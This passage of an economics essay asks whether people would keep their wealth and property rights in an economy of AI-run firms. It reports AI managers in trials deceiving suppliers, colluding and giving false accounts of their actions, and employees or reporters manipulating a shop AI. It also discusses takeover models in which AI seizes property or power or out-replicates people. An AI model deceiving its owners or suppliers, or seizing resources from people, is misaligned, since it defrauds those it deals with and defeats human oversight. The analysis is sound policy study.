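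But breeders can only select for traits they can see. In *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, Ely and Szentes (2024) ask whether buyers in a competitive market could stop machines from multiplying at people's expense. Their paper contains the full version of the "mutant" machine model that Hadfield and Koh summarise.

Each machine in the model lasts for one period and uses electricity to produce output. Its software determines how to divide this output. A machine of type h uses the first h units to build h copies of itself, including its software, and turns the rest into goods for people. People own all the firms and electricity, and they decide how much electricity each machine gets, so they can unplug any machine.

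The efficient type is h = 1, because each machine then replaces itself and makes as many goods as possible. Suppose a normal machine produces three units of output, one copy of itself and two units of goods. A software error creates a machine that makes 1.1 copies and 1.9 units of goods. If one machine in a million has this error and nobody interferes, the altered machines will be as common as normal ones after 145 generations.

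Buyers can prevent this if they know exactly what each machine will do. A firm with a normal machine pays 1 for it, sells a copy of it for 1, sells its goods for 2 and pays 2 for electricity, so it breaks even. Once buyers can recognise altered machines, the price of those machines can fall to zero. A firm that has one then earns 1.9 from its goods and nothing from the copies, which is less than the 2 it would pay for electricity, so it unplugs the machine.

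Firms don't have to care about humanity to contain altered machines, since each firm is only avoiding a loss. But containment depends on altered machines selling for less. If they still sold for 1, the extra copies would exactly make up for the missing goods, so the firm would break even, keep the machine running and help it spread.

When buyers can't tell machines apart, all machines sell for the same price and get the same electricity, so those that make more copies of themselves take over. In the only stable outcome, there are so many machines that each gets just enough electricity to replace itself. People still own every firm and all the electricity, but they consume nothing. Electricity is free because no machine uses it to make anything people want.

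Ely and Szentes consider a third case the most realistic, in which buyers see an imperfect count of how many copies a machine made. Suppose the count is never wrong by more than 0.1. A normal machine makes one copy, so any count above 1.1 exposes an altered machine. If buyers scrap all the copies made by every machine they catch, altered machines multiply each generation by

h × chance of not being caught

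The table applies this formula to two kinds of counting error. With tapering errors, the likelihood of a mistake falls steadily as its size increases, reaching zero at 0.1. With flat errors, every mistake up to 0.1 is equally likely.

| Extra copies a machine makes | Chance of being caught, tapering errors | Change in numbers per generation | Chance of being caught, flat errors | Change in numbers per generation |
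|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | +0.5% | 5% | −4% |
| 5% | 12.5% | −8% | 25% | −21% |
| 10% | 50% | −45% | 50% | −45% |

If larger errors in the count are less likely than smaller ones, buyers stop the machines that make the most extra copies from spreading, but miss the one that makes 1% more. They would catch it only if the count were at least 0.09 too high, which is very rare. Ely and Szentes prove that however accurate the count is, some alteration is small enough to spread. The only stable outcome is again one in which machines make only machines.

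The proof assumes that inspection errors taper off smoothly, as real ones probably do. It doesn't show that every imperfection is fatal, because with the flat errors in the table, scrapping all copies of every exposed machine would contain alterations of any size.

The theorem also doesn't predict how long the takeover would take. In the example, altered machines that start as one in a million need about 2,800 generations to become as common as normal ones. If the count were ten times as accurate, even the fastest-spreading alteration would need about 276,000 generations. Better inspection can't stop the takeover in the model, but it could delay it for longer than anyone is likely to care about.

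Some of the model's assumptions are also easy to doubt. Its machines install their own software on their copies. A real factory could instead install a stored master file and check that every copy matches it, without understanding how the software works. This wouldn't help if AI systems designed their own successors, because a successor could have different aims even if every file was copied perfectly.

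People in the model also never act together. Once every machine makes only machines, no single firm can gain by changing course, but a government could stop supplying electricity to the worst ones. The model is therefore a good reason not to rely on prices alone, but a much weaker reason to expect human consumption to fall to zero.

### What AI managers have done with real money

Existing trials test only whether an AI system can run a small business at all. Nobody has yet run a trial in which AI-run firms compete for decades.

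Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. A version of Claude, the company's AI model, set prices and looked for suppliers, while people delivered the goods and stocked the shelves. At first the shop lost money, partly because employees talked the AI into selling tungsten cubes below cost. With newer models, better tools and compulsory price checks, it had few loss-making weeks by late 2025.

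Anthropic also put an AI chief executive, called Seymour Cash, in charge of the shopkeeper. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled, and Cash approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic thinks the shop may have started making money despite Cash, which shared many of the shopkeeper's weaknesses because both used the same model.

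The biggest threat to the owners' control during the trial came from an employee's joke. During a vote on what to call the chief executive, the employee persuaded the AI shopkeeper, without any evidence, that a whole department had voted for "Big Dawg", and then suggested "Big Mihir" after a colleague. The shopkeeper announced that Mihir had been elected as the actual chief executive, and the organisers had to step in. An AI manager that employees can fool this easily could hand a firm to a thief while trying to be helpful.

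Reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* did more damage when they tested the system in their newsroom. They got it to give away its stock, and it ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, according to Futurism.

Andon Labs, the company that built the shop's hardware and software, has since moved on to larger businesses. The AI running its café in Stockholm advertised for a barista, interviewed applicants by phone and made job offers (Fortune, 2026). The table compares the café with some of the company's other trials.

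| Trial | Starting money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated vending machine, one year | $500 | $15,515 for the best model, GPT-6 Astra |
| Stockholm café, opened April 2026 | Over $21,000 | Under $5,000 left in May |
| San Francisco shop, opened 2026 | $100,000 | $60,000 left in September |
| Fifteen online businesses, 77 hours | $1,000 each | All lost money |

Much of the café's early spending went on one-time set-up costs, but some was careless. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, reports that the AI ordered 3,000 rubber gloves, as well as canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. Andon Labs suspects that it forgot earlier orders once they no longer fitted in its working memory. Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, reports that by November the café had fewer than ten purchases on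 most days, and that on many days running the AI cost at least as much as the café took in.

An AI manages the San Francisco shop, which sells board games, paperbacks and a few snacks. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes a clerk who says, "It's almost like I'm running the store", with an AI that has a checklist. Stan's *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (2026) reports that the AI fired another worker, who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after forgetting its own lateness policy. An entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), adds that the AI gave false accounts of its actions.

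The fifteen online businesses used some of the newest models available, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. One of them, Same Day Funeral Programs, made two sales and lost $503, according to Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first, although it sold nothing and lost an average of $89 per business (Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*). The other models lost more. Few human start-ups make a profit within 77 hours either, so this trial is weak evidence about what AI managers could do in a year.

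AI managers do better in simulations, but the best result is still only about a quarter of the $63,000 a year that Andon Labs thinks a strong human strategy could reach (Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*). Their conduct is more worrying. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that all three models deceived their suppliers. Claude Opus 5.5 invented price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 had a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments.

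These three didn't collude with one another, but models in an earlier test did. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon undercut it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). According to a Ukrainian account by Dmytro Sizov (2026), the models agreed to sell drinks for at least $2.15, and Sol immediately charged $2.14. When Claude Opus 5 matched that price, Sol asked the management to punish Opus. The simulated management was just an automatic reply and never intervened.

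The early shopkeeper lost its owner's money by being too kind to customers, while the newer models made money partly by cheating suppliers. Neither is evidence that AI managers keep profits from shareholders, and most of the real businesses had no profits to keep. But a manager that gives suppliers false figures could also give them to its owners, and owners who look only at the bank balance might reward it for deceiving everyone else.

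### Companies that nobody owns

An AI-run company might have no owners to work for. In 2014 the American law professor Shawn Bayern described how someone could create one. The founder sets up a limited liability company, or LLC, a flexible type of American company whose owners, called members, write most of its rules. The founder writes rules that require the company to do whatever a particular piece of software decides, gives the company some money, and then resigns. This leaves the software in charge of a company with no members.

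The company would be a legal person even though the software running it wouldn't. Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, argues that the company's rights would become "effectively rights of the algorithm". *Beware of the billion-dollar business with zero employees* (Davis, 2026) lists some of these rights from LoPucki's work, including owning property, signing contracts and spending money on political campaigns.

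An LLC without members faces serious legal objections. Many states base their LLC laws on a model act that dissolves a company after 90 days without members. Bayern argued that the company's own rules could override this, but the lawyer Matthew Scherer replied that courts were unlikely to accept a reading of the law that its drafters had never intended. Two LLCs that owned each other might avoid dissolution, since each would have a member. Ordinary corporations offer less room for AI control, because Delaware requires all their directors to be human and Britain requires at least one.

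In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), an American appeals court ruled that a machine can't be the author of a copyrighted work, partly because a machine can't own property. Utah passed a law in 2024 against recognising AI as a legal person. Neither defeats Bayern's argument, because in it the company owns the property. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would go further than Utah's law by also stopping AI systems from serving as directors or managers.

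Davis wants company law to require firms to disclose their owners and directors, so that only people could own them. LoPucki doubts that any one government could enforce such a rule, because companies can register wherever the law suits them. Delaware gets around a quarter of its state budget from company registrations and related fees, so it has a strong reason to please companies. *Ascended Economy?* suggests that software might not even need a company. A ride-hailing app could take payment in bitcoin and offer part of its income to anyone who supplied its computing power.

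Ownerless wealth already exists in a less risky form. A foundation that nobody owns controls Novo Nordisk, the Danish company that makes Ozempic. The foundation has a human board and a charitable purpose, and Danish authorities supervise it. An AI-run foundation could be harmless too. Alexander imagines a philanthropist setting one up to fund mathematical research, and notes that it would have only as much influence as its money could buy. That limit would be much less reassuring if the foundation reinvested all its income for a century instead of spending it.

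### What would still discipline managers

Human managers have always been tempted to put their own interests first, and shareholders have still done well on the whole. In 1986 the economist Michael Jensen used American oil companies to show that the temptation is strongest when a company has far more cash than good places to invest it. High oil prices had put these companies in that position, and many kept drilling or bought unrelated businesses instead of paying their shareholders, until takeovers, or the threat of them, forced some to stop.

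Competition for investors would do least to control AI-run firms when they were growing fastest, because very profitable firms can fund their own growth. If a company needs outside money for a $100 million factory, it has to be more careful, since investors can refuse unless they trust it to pay them back. A company that already makes $100 million a year can build the factory without asking them. Firms that earn a 20% return each year and reinvest it all can double in size in less than four years without new investors. At 100%, they can double every year.

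Owners could deal with part of this problem in advance by making dividends compulsory. American real estate investment trusts, which own property on behalf of shareholders, have to distribute at least 90% of their taxable income to keep their tax status. AI-run firms could have a similar rule in their founding documents. Shareholders who wanted faster growth could reinvest their dividends. The rule would still depend on honest accounts, since a firm could keep its profits by disguising them as costs.

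Takeovers might even become easier, because a new owner could replace an AI manager in an afternoon, while replacing a chief executive is slow and expensive. The new manager might have the same faults, though, if it used the same model.

Auditing has this problem too. Suppose an auditor misses one false account in ten. Adding a second, equally accurate auditor whose mistakes are unrelated would reduce that to one in a hundred, but adding a copy that misses the same accounts would leave it at one in ten. Seymour Cash was a poor check on the shopkeeper for much the same reason. Using models from different developers would help, as long as they made different mistakes.

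Owners can check some things without understanding the AI. They can count the machines in a warehouse, ask the bank for the balance and see whether the dividend has arrived. They can also plant false invoices to test whether an AI auditor reports them. Judging whether a new factory was a good investment is much harder, and owners would probably have to rely on AI for that.

Human auditors are not always reliable. Arthur Andersen approved the accounts of the energy company Enron before its collapse in 2001, while earning large consulting fees from it. An AI auditor that the firm chose and paid for might be just as reluctant to find problems, so it matters who hires the auditor as well as whether the auditor is human.

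Small shareholders have little reason to do this checking themselves. A household that gets $2 a year in dividends won't spend $500 on an independent audit, even if every other household would benefit. A public fund that owned a tenth of every company could afford its own auditors and engineers, and would have enough votes to make managers answer their questions.

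## Whether human property rights would last

A public fund with good auditors can make a company pay what it owes, but only while the courts recognise the fund as an owner. AI systems could end that protection by taking over violently. People could also lose what they own through a change in the law, a heavy tax or a sale they felt unable to refuse.

### Why AI-run firms might leave human property alone

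AI-run firms would need property law for their own business. A mine that sells ore on credit must be able to collect the debt, and a steelmaker won't build a furnace that a rival can take. Partly for this reason, Barnett expects AI systems to respect human property, though he thinks wages may well fall below subsistence. In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, he proposes letting AI agents own themselves and make contracts within the existing legal system.

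A law that protected only AI-run firms would meet the same need. Guive Assadi of Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI developers, explains in *The case for AI property rights* why firms might still want the law to cover people. He asks why the other 49 American states don't amend the constitution and seize everything in Alaska. They could easily win a war over it, and the property there, excluding what the federal government owns, is worth about $1 trillion, or nearly $3,000 for each American outside Alaska.

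Assadi's main answer is that owners everywhere would wonder whether they were next. If they invested less and national output fell by just 1%, the average American would lose about $900 a year, which would cancel out the $3,000 in less than four years. This deterrent doesn't depend on anyone needing Alaskans' work, so it could also protect people who live entirely on rent and dividends. AI systems might have especially strong reason for concern, because newer models will eventually make them obsolete too.

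Assadi's main historical evidence is Russia after the revolution. The Bolsheviks seized almost all land and factories. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *48* (2026), he says industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%. But Russia was also fighting a civil war, and the Bolsheviks took property from nearly everyone, so these falls are weak evidence about what would happen if property were seized from one group whose members no longer work.

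Two later seizures are more useful examples. In 1972 Uganda's dictator, Idi Amin, expelled the country's Asian minority, who ran much of its trade and industry, and gave their businesses to his supporters. Many of the businesses collapsed. In the late 1940s Japan's government, under American occupation, made landlords sell about 80% of the farmland they rented out, for payments that inflation soon made almost worthless. Farming carried on, and Japan's economy became one of the fastest-growing in the world.

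Uganda lost the people who knew how to run its businesses, while most of the Japanese landlords had only collected rent. In a fully automated economy, people would be much more like the landlords.

A single firm could also profit from seizing people's property even if the seizure hurt AI-run firms as a whole. Imagine 100 equal firms, one of which takes a plot of land that earns 1 unit of income a year. If the fear this causes costs the firms a total of 20 units a year, the thief's share of that loss is only 0.2 units, so it still gains 0.8. The other 99 firms have reason to punish it, but only if they believe that a firm that robs people might rob them next.

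Daniel Filan, who interviewed Assadi, doubts that they would believe this. He suggests that firms could distinguish owners who produce something from owners who don't, and feel safe because they are productive themselves. Assadi replies that the weaker AI systems would expect to stop being productive one day, and might refuse to work for the same wages once they saw what happened to people. Filan answers that developers might design AI systems to be easy to upgrade, so that they never become obsolete.

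Assadi accepts that his argument fails if one AI system outgrows everyone else, because that system would have nobody to reassure. The argument also fails if AI systems can cooperate so well that they don't need property law, or if they agree on property rights for AI alone. He considers all of these unlikely, and puts the chance of a runaway improvement in AI software at 5–10%.

### Whether trade is better than war

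Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, make a different case, based on what AI systems and people could gain from each other. They start with today's law, under which an AI system is property and its owner may shut it down. An AI system whose goals differ from its owner's has reason to resist, and people have reason to strike first. Salib and Goldstein illustrate this with the invented payoffs below.

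| | People attack | People leave AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI gets 5,000, people get 0 |
| **AI leaves people alone** | AI gets 0, people get 5,000 | 3,000 each |

AI gets more by attacking whether people attack (1,000 instead of 0) or not (5,000 instead of 3,000). The same is true for people, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although they would get 3,000 each if neither attacked.

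Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. A single trade is worth only 3 to each side, but trade can continue indefinitely unless one side attacks. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained more than the 5,000 it could have won by attacking.

They ignore the possibility that either side values later gains less than earlier ones, and write that including it would generally just mean more trades were needed. But more trades aren't always enough. If each trade is worth 0.1% less than the one before, all future trades together are worth at most 3 ÷ 0.001 = 3,000, however long they continue, and attacking yields more. At 0.01%, they are worth up to 30,000, and trading yields more. Peace in this model therefore requires trade to be frequent, or both sides to be very patient.

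Even then, peace and mutual attack are both stable outcomes. A side that expects an attack gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by waiting, so peace requires each side to trust the other. Salib and Goldstein hope legal rights would help build that trust.

War also destroys things that both sides want. In another example, war would destroy 20% of all resources, and each side would have an even chance of winning the rest. Each could therefore expect 40% from fighting, so both would prefer a settlement that gave each half.

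If AI instead has a 95% chance of winning, it can expect 76% from a war, and people can expect 4%. A settlement that leaves people with 5% is then better than war for both sides. People who started with most of the world's land and shares could therefore lose nearly all of it without a war.

Even a settlement that suits both sides may fail. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein argues that people and AI would find it hard to judge each other's strength and to make promises the other side could trust. If AI is likely to be much stronger in five years, people have little reason to believe it will still accept today's terms then.

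Salib and Goldstein's argument also depends on people continuing to have something useful to offer AI systems. Trading land or computers could keep the peace only until those resources had changed hands. After that, peace would depend on human work staying useful. They rely on Smith's argument that a shortage of compute would leave work for people, but accept that it fails if AI runs short of energy instead. In that case, they write, AI would have a strong incentive to take the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark".

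They would not give AI systems every right people have. They oppose a right to reproduce, because AI systems could copy themselves so fast that they would soon outnumber people and no longer have a reason to keep the peace. They also want laws against AI systems buying weapons or improving themselves without human oversight. The threat of a fine could deter an AI system with money and contracts from breaking these laws, but not one that expects to be shut down anyway.

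Legal rights for AI would also have drawbacks for people. Filan points out that companies would have less reason to build AI systems if those systems kept their wages. Assadi suggests that developers could train AI systems to hand over their earnings, or that the law could reserve part of those earnings for developers. Whatever the AI systems kept would add to the wealth that no person owns, so the same rights might leave people with a smaller share of the world's wealth while making their property safer.

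### When seizure would pay

Today, most of a country's income comes from its people's work, which an invader can't easily steal. The forum post *AGI & War* gives the example of Mexico, which the United States could probably conquer but would gain little from, because Mexicans produce most of what makes Mexico valuable and are more useful as trading partners. With AGI, an invader could take the land and minerals and run its own machines there.

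The invented figures below show what AI-run firms would gain or lose each year if they seized all the land that people own. The firms' total output before the seizure is 100.

| | People still do much of the work | Full automation, other owners are frightened | Full automation, other owners feel safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent the firms no longer pay | +5 | +10 | +10 |
| Human work they lose | −40 | 0 | 0 |
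| Investment lost through fear | −15 | −15 | −1 |
| Cost of fighting, spread over many years | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| **Total** | **−52** | **−7** | **+7** |

While people still work, seizing their land would cause the firms a disastrous loss. Full automation removes most of that loss, and the protection of people's land then depends almost entirely on how other owners react. In the last two columns, the firms gain from seizure if fear among those owners reduces output by less than 8.

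Economic growth would make the cost of fighting less important. In Barnett's formula, a hundredfold increase in labour and capital raised total rent 63-fold, which would take the 10 in the table to 630. The cost of defeating people might stay at about 2. The investment lost to fear would grow with the economy, so the firms would mainly weigh that loss against the rent they saved.

Firms would gain less by taking people's property if people owned less. If people's land brought in only 1% of output, even mild alarm among other owners would cost the firms more than they gained by taking it. But this is poor protection, since it works best for people who have already lost most of their share.

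The table also assumes that AI-run firms care only about money. Developers try to train AI systems to respect people and obey the law, and a system that did both wouldn't take the land even if taking it were profitable. The calculation matters if that training fails, or if the systems that grow fastest are the ones that respect people and the law least.

### Secure property for some people

A government can protect one group's property very well while taking another's. Justin Farrell and colleagues estimated in 2021 that Native Americans in the United States have lost almost 99% of the land they once occupied. Other Americans bought farms and built railways on that land, and borrowed against it, with little fear that the government would take it from them.

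Much of the transfer of Native American land looked legal. The United States ratified about 370 treaties with Native American nations between 1778 and 1871, and in many of them the nations gave up land in exchange for money or promises of protection. In 1823 the Supreme Court held that tribes could sell their land only to the federal government, so they couldn't use rival offers to get a better price.

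The Cherokee tried hard to use American law. They adopted a written constitution in 1827, and in 1832 the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia had no authority over their territory. In 1835 a small faction signed a treaty giving up the nation's remaining land in the Southeast for $5 million, although most Cherokee opposed it. Soldiers then forced about 16,000 people to move west, and perhaps 4,000 of them died.

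Assadi argues that the removal was a mistake even for the government, because other tribes stopped trusting its offers and the resulting wars were expensive. That may be right, but the removal didn't frighten white landowners, whose reaction is the closest parallel to how AI-run firms might react if someone robbed people. Those landowners had a clear reason to think they were safe because of their race, and AI-run firms could likewise think they were safe because they are run by AIs.

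Later losses came mainly through laws and sales. Native Americans held about 138 million acres in 1887, when Congress began dividing the reservations into individual plots, which it said would help the owners. By 1934 Native Americans had 48 million acres left. The government had bought or opened to settlers about 60 million acres that it called surplus, and individual owners had lost about 27 million more, often by selling cheaply or failing to pay property tax.

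The law originally banned owners from selling their plots for 25 years, but in 1906 Congress let officials lift the ban early. The limits on sales in Korinek's "human reservation" would have to last much longer than that.

Many English villagers lost land they had never formally owned. Between 1604 and 1914, Parliament passed over 5,200 acts to enclose open fields and commons, covering 6.8 million acres, about a fifth of England. An act usually needed the support of people who owned at least three-quarters of the land by value, so a few large owners could outvote the rest of the village.

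When commons were enclosed, people with a legal right to use them generally received a plot or some money, but those who used them only by custom usually got nothing. This was a serious loss. The historian Jane Humphries estimated that a cow grazing on the common could be worth nearly half a labourer's wages. Leander Heldring and colleagues found that enclosure raised crop yields but made landownership more unequal.

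AI-run firms could gain a lot by similar means without breaking any law that protects private property. City residents rely on rivers, public land and clean air that they don't own. If votes on how to use these depended on wealth, or if officials sold them to the highest bidder, people could lose them while still owning all their houses and shares.

### Governments that no longer need taxpayers

Governments that protect human property can also take it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that states serve their citizens partly because they depend on them. Citizens pay taxes, staff the army and police, and apply the law as judges and officials. AI could do all this work and produce the income that governments tax.

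In rich countries, income tax and social security contributions provide about half of all tax revenue, while taxes on company profits provide roughly an eighth. A government that depends on taxing wages has a financial reason to help people earn more. If it pays $10,000 for a training course that raises someone's lifetime earnings by $50,000, and it collects 30% of the increase, it gets back $15,000. If AI has made the skill almost worthless and the course adds only $5,000, the government gets back $1,500.

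Some writers call this loss of incentive the intelligence curse, after the "resource curse" said to affect countries rich in oil or minerals. A government that relied on taxes from a few AI companies would worry far more about those companies leaving than about workers' skills.

Governments also depend on police and soldiers, who can refuse orders. In October 1989, around 70,000 people marched against the government in the East German city of Leipzig, and the security forces held back. The regime fell within months. Robots and surveillance systems that followed every order would remove this limit on what a government can do.

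Redistribution could make the problem worse. Kulveit and colleagues point out that a government gains power over its citizens when it pays them out of AI profits instead of depending on their taxes. Someone who lives on a state payment could lose their entire income for criticising the government, while a worker could still be paid by a private employer. This is a good reason for people to own some land or shares directly, although a government with a robot police force could take those as well.

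The argument's weakness is that it includes little about elections. A voter who pays no tax has the same vote as a millionaire, so politicians who want to stay in office would still have a reason to protect people's property. To explain how governments would escape that pressure, Kulveit and colleagues suggest that elections might continue while officials relied on AI systems to write the laws and advise on what was possible.

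### What oil-rich countries show

Governments funded mainly by oil give some idea of what happens when a state depends less on its citizens' work. Their record is much more mixed than some writers on AI suggest. *Position* (2026), which argues for taxing AI before governments lose their reason to do so, claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is badly wrong about Oman at least.

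The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compared Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both were very poor in the early 1970s, both have had authoritarian rulers since, and both later received just over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109.

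Eibl and Hertog think the difference depends on whether rulers feared a revolt. Oman's government was fighting a rebellion in the early 1970s and had good reason to win people over with schools and clinics. If they are right, a dictator with reliable robot soldiers would have less reason to provide such services, because a revolt would be much less of a threat.

Norway is the usual example of a country that avoided the resource curse. In recent years oil and gas have provided roughly 30% of government revenue, and the state's investment fund is worth about $2 trillion, or over $350,000 for each Norwegian. Norway was already a stable democracy with honest officials when companies found oil there in 1969. The government still taxes workers, though, so Norway doesn't show what would happen if their work lost its value.

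Venezuela shows that an elected government isn't enough. It began holding competitive elections in 1958, earlier than many countries, but its democracy later broke down, and its economy shrank by about three-quarters between 2013 and 2021.

Researchers also disagree about whether oil does harm on average. In 2016, Tomas Havranek and colleagues reviewed 43 studies of how natural resources affect economic growth. About 40% of the results showed harm, 40% showed no clear effect and 20% showed a benefit. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods, in some cases back to 1800, and found no general tendency for oil and minerals to make them more authoritarian.

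Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross replied in 2014 that the harm appeared only after the 1970s, when many governments took control of oil fields from foreign companies and started collecting most of the money. If they are right, it matters a great deal whether the profits from AI go straight to governments or to many private owners.

This evidence gives no reason to think that governments must abandon citizens they don't need. It suggests that countries should build strong institutions before the money arrives. But even the worst oil states still need human soldiers, officials and engineers, so their record doesn't show what a government would do if it needed nobody.

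### Owners who lost their economic role

Several groups have kept an income after the work that justified it disappeared. Japan's samurai were a hereditary warrior class who, with their families, made up about 5% of the population and lived on stipends paid in rice. In 1873 the government began conscripting ordinary men into a modern army, so it no longer needed the samurai. Three years later it replaced their stipends with bonds that paid most of them less.

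The price of rice roughly doubled by 1880, so the fixed interest on those bonds bought about half as much rice. Some samurai rebelled in 1877, and the new conscript army defeated them. Others became officials, teachers or police officers. People in an economy of AI-run firms wouldn't have that option if AI could do those jobs better.

Irish landlords, who had allies in the British Parliament, did much better out of a forced change than Japan's landlords, who faced an occupying army. From 1903 the British government lent tenants the money to buy their farms and paid landlords a 12% bonus for selling. Landlords gave up most of Ireland's farmland over the following decades, but they received valuable compensation.

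A commenter on *Give AIs a stake in the future*, an essay on Patel's website, argues that groups who lose their economic power rarely keep their political power, and cites Europe's aristocrats. Britain's nobles did lose most of their political power. The House of Lords gave up its veto over most laws in 1911, and the tax on the largest inheritances reached 80% in 1949. Yet the campaigner Guy Shrubsole estimated in 2019 that the aristocracy and gentry still owned about 30% of England.

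This is one of the more hopeful precedents for people, since a small class with little political power and no special economic role has kept a great deal of land. Some sold their estates to pay the taxes, but many used trusts and tax exemptions that Parliament had left in place. Widespread home ownership may also have helped. By the 1970s more than half of British households owned their homes, so a law that threatened the dukes' ownership of their land could have worried millions of other voters.

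People might get similar protection if their property were hard to separate from that of AI-run firms. If both owned shares in the same funds and held land under the same titles, it would be hard to write a law against human owners that didn't alarm the firms. Reserving land for people would keep it out of the market, but a future government would then know exactly which land to take.
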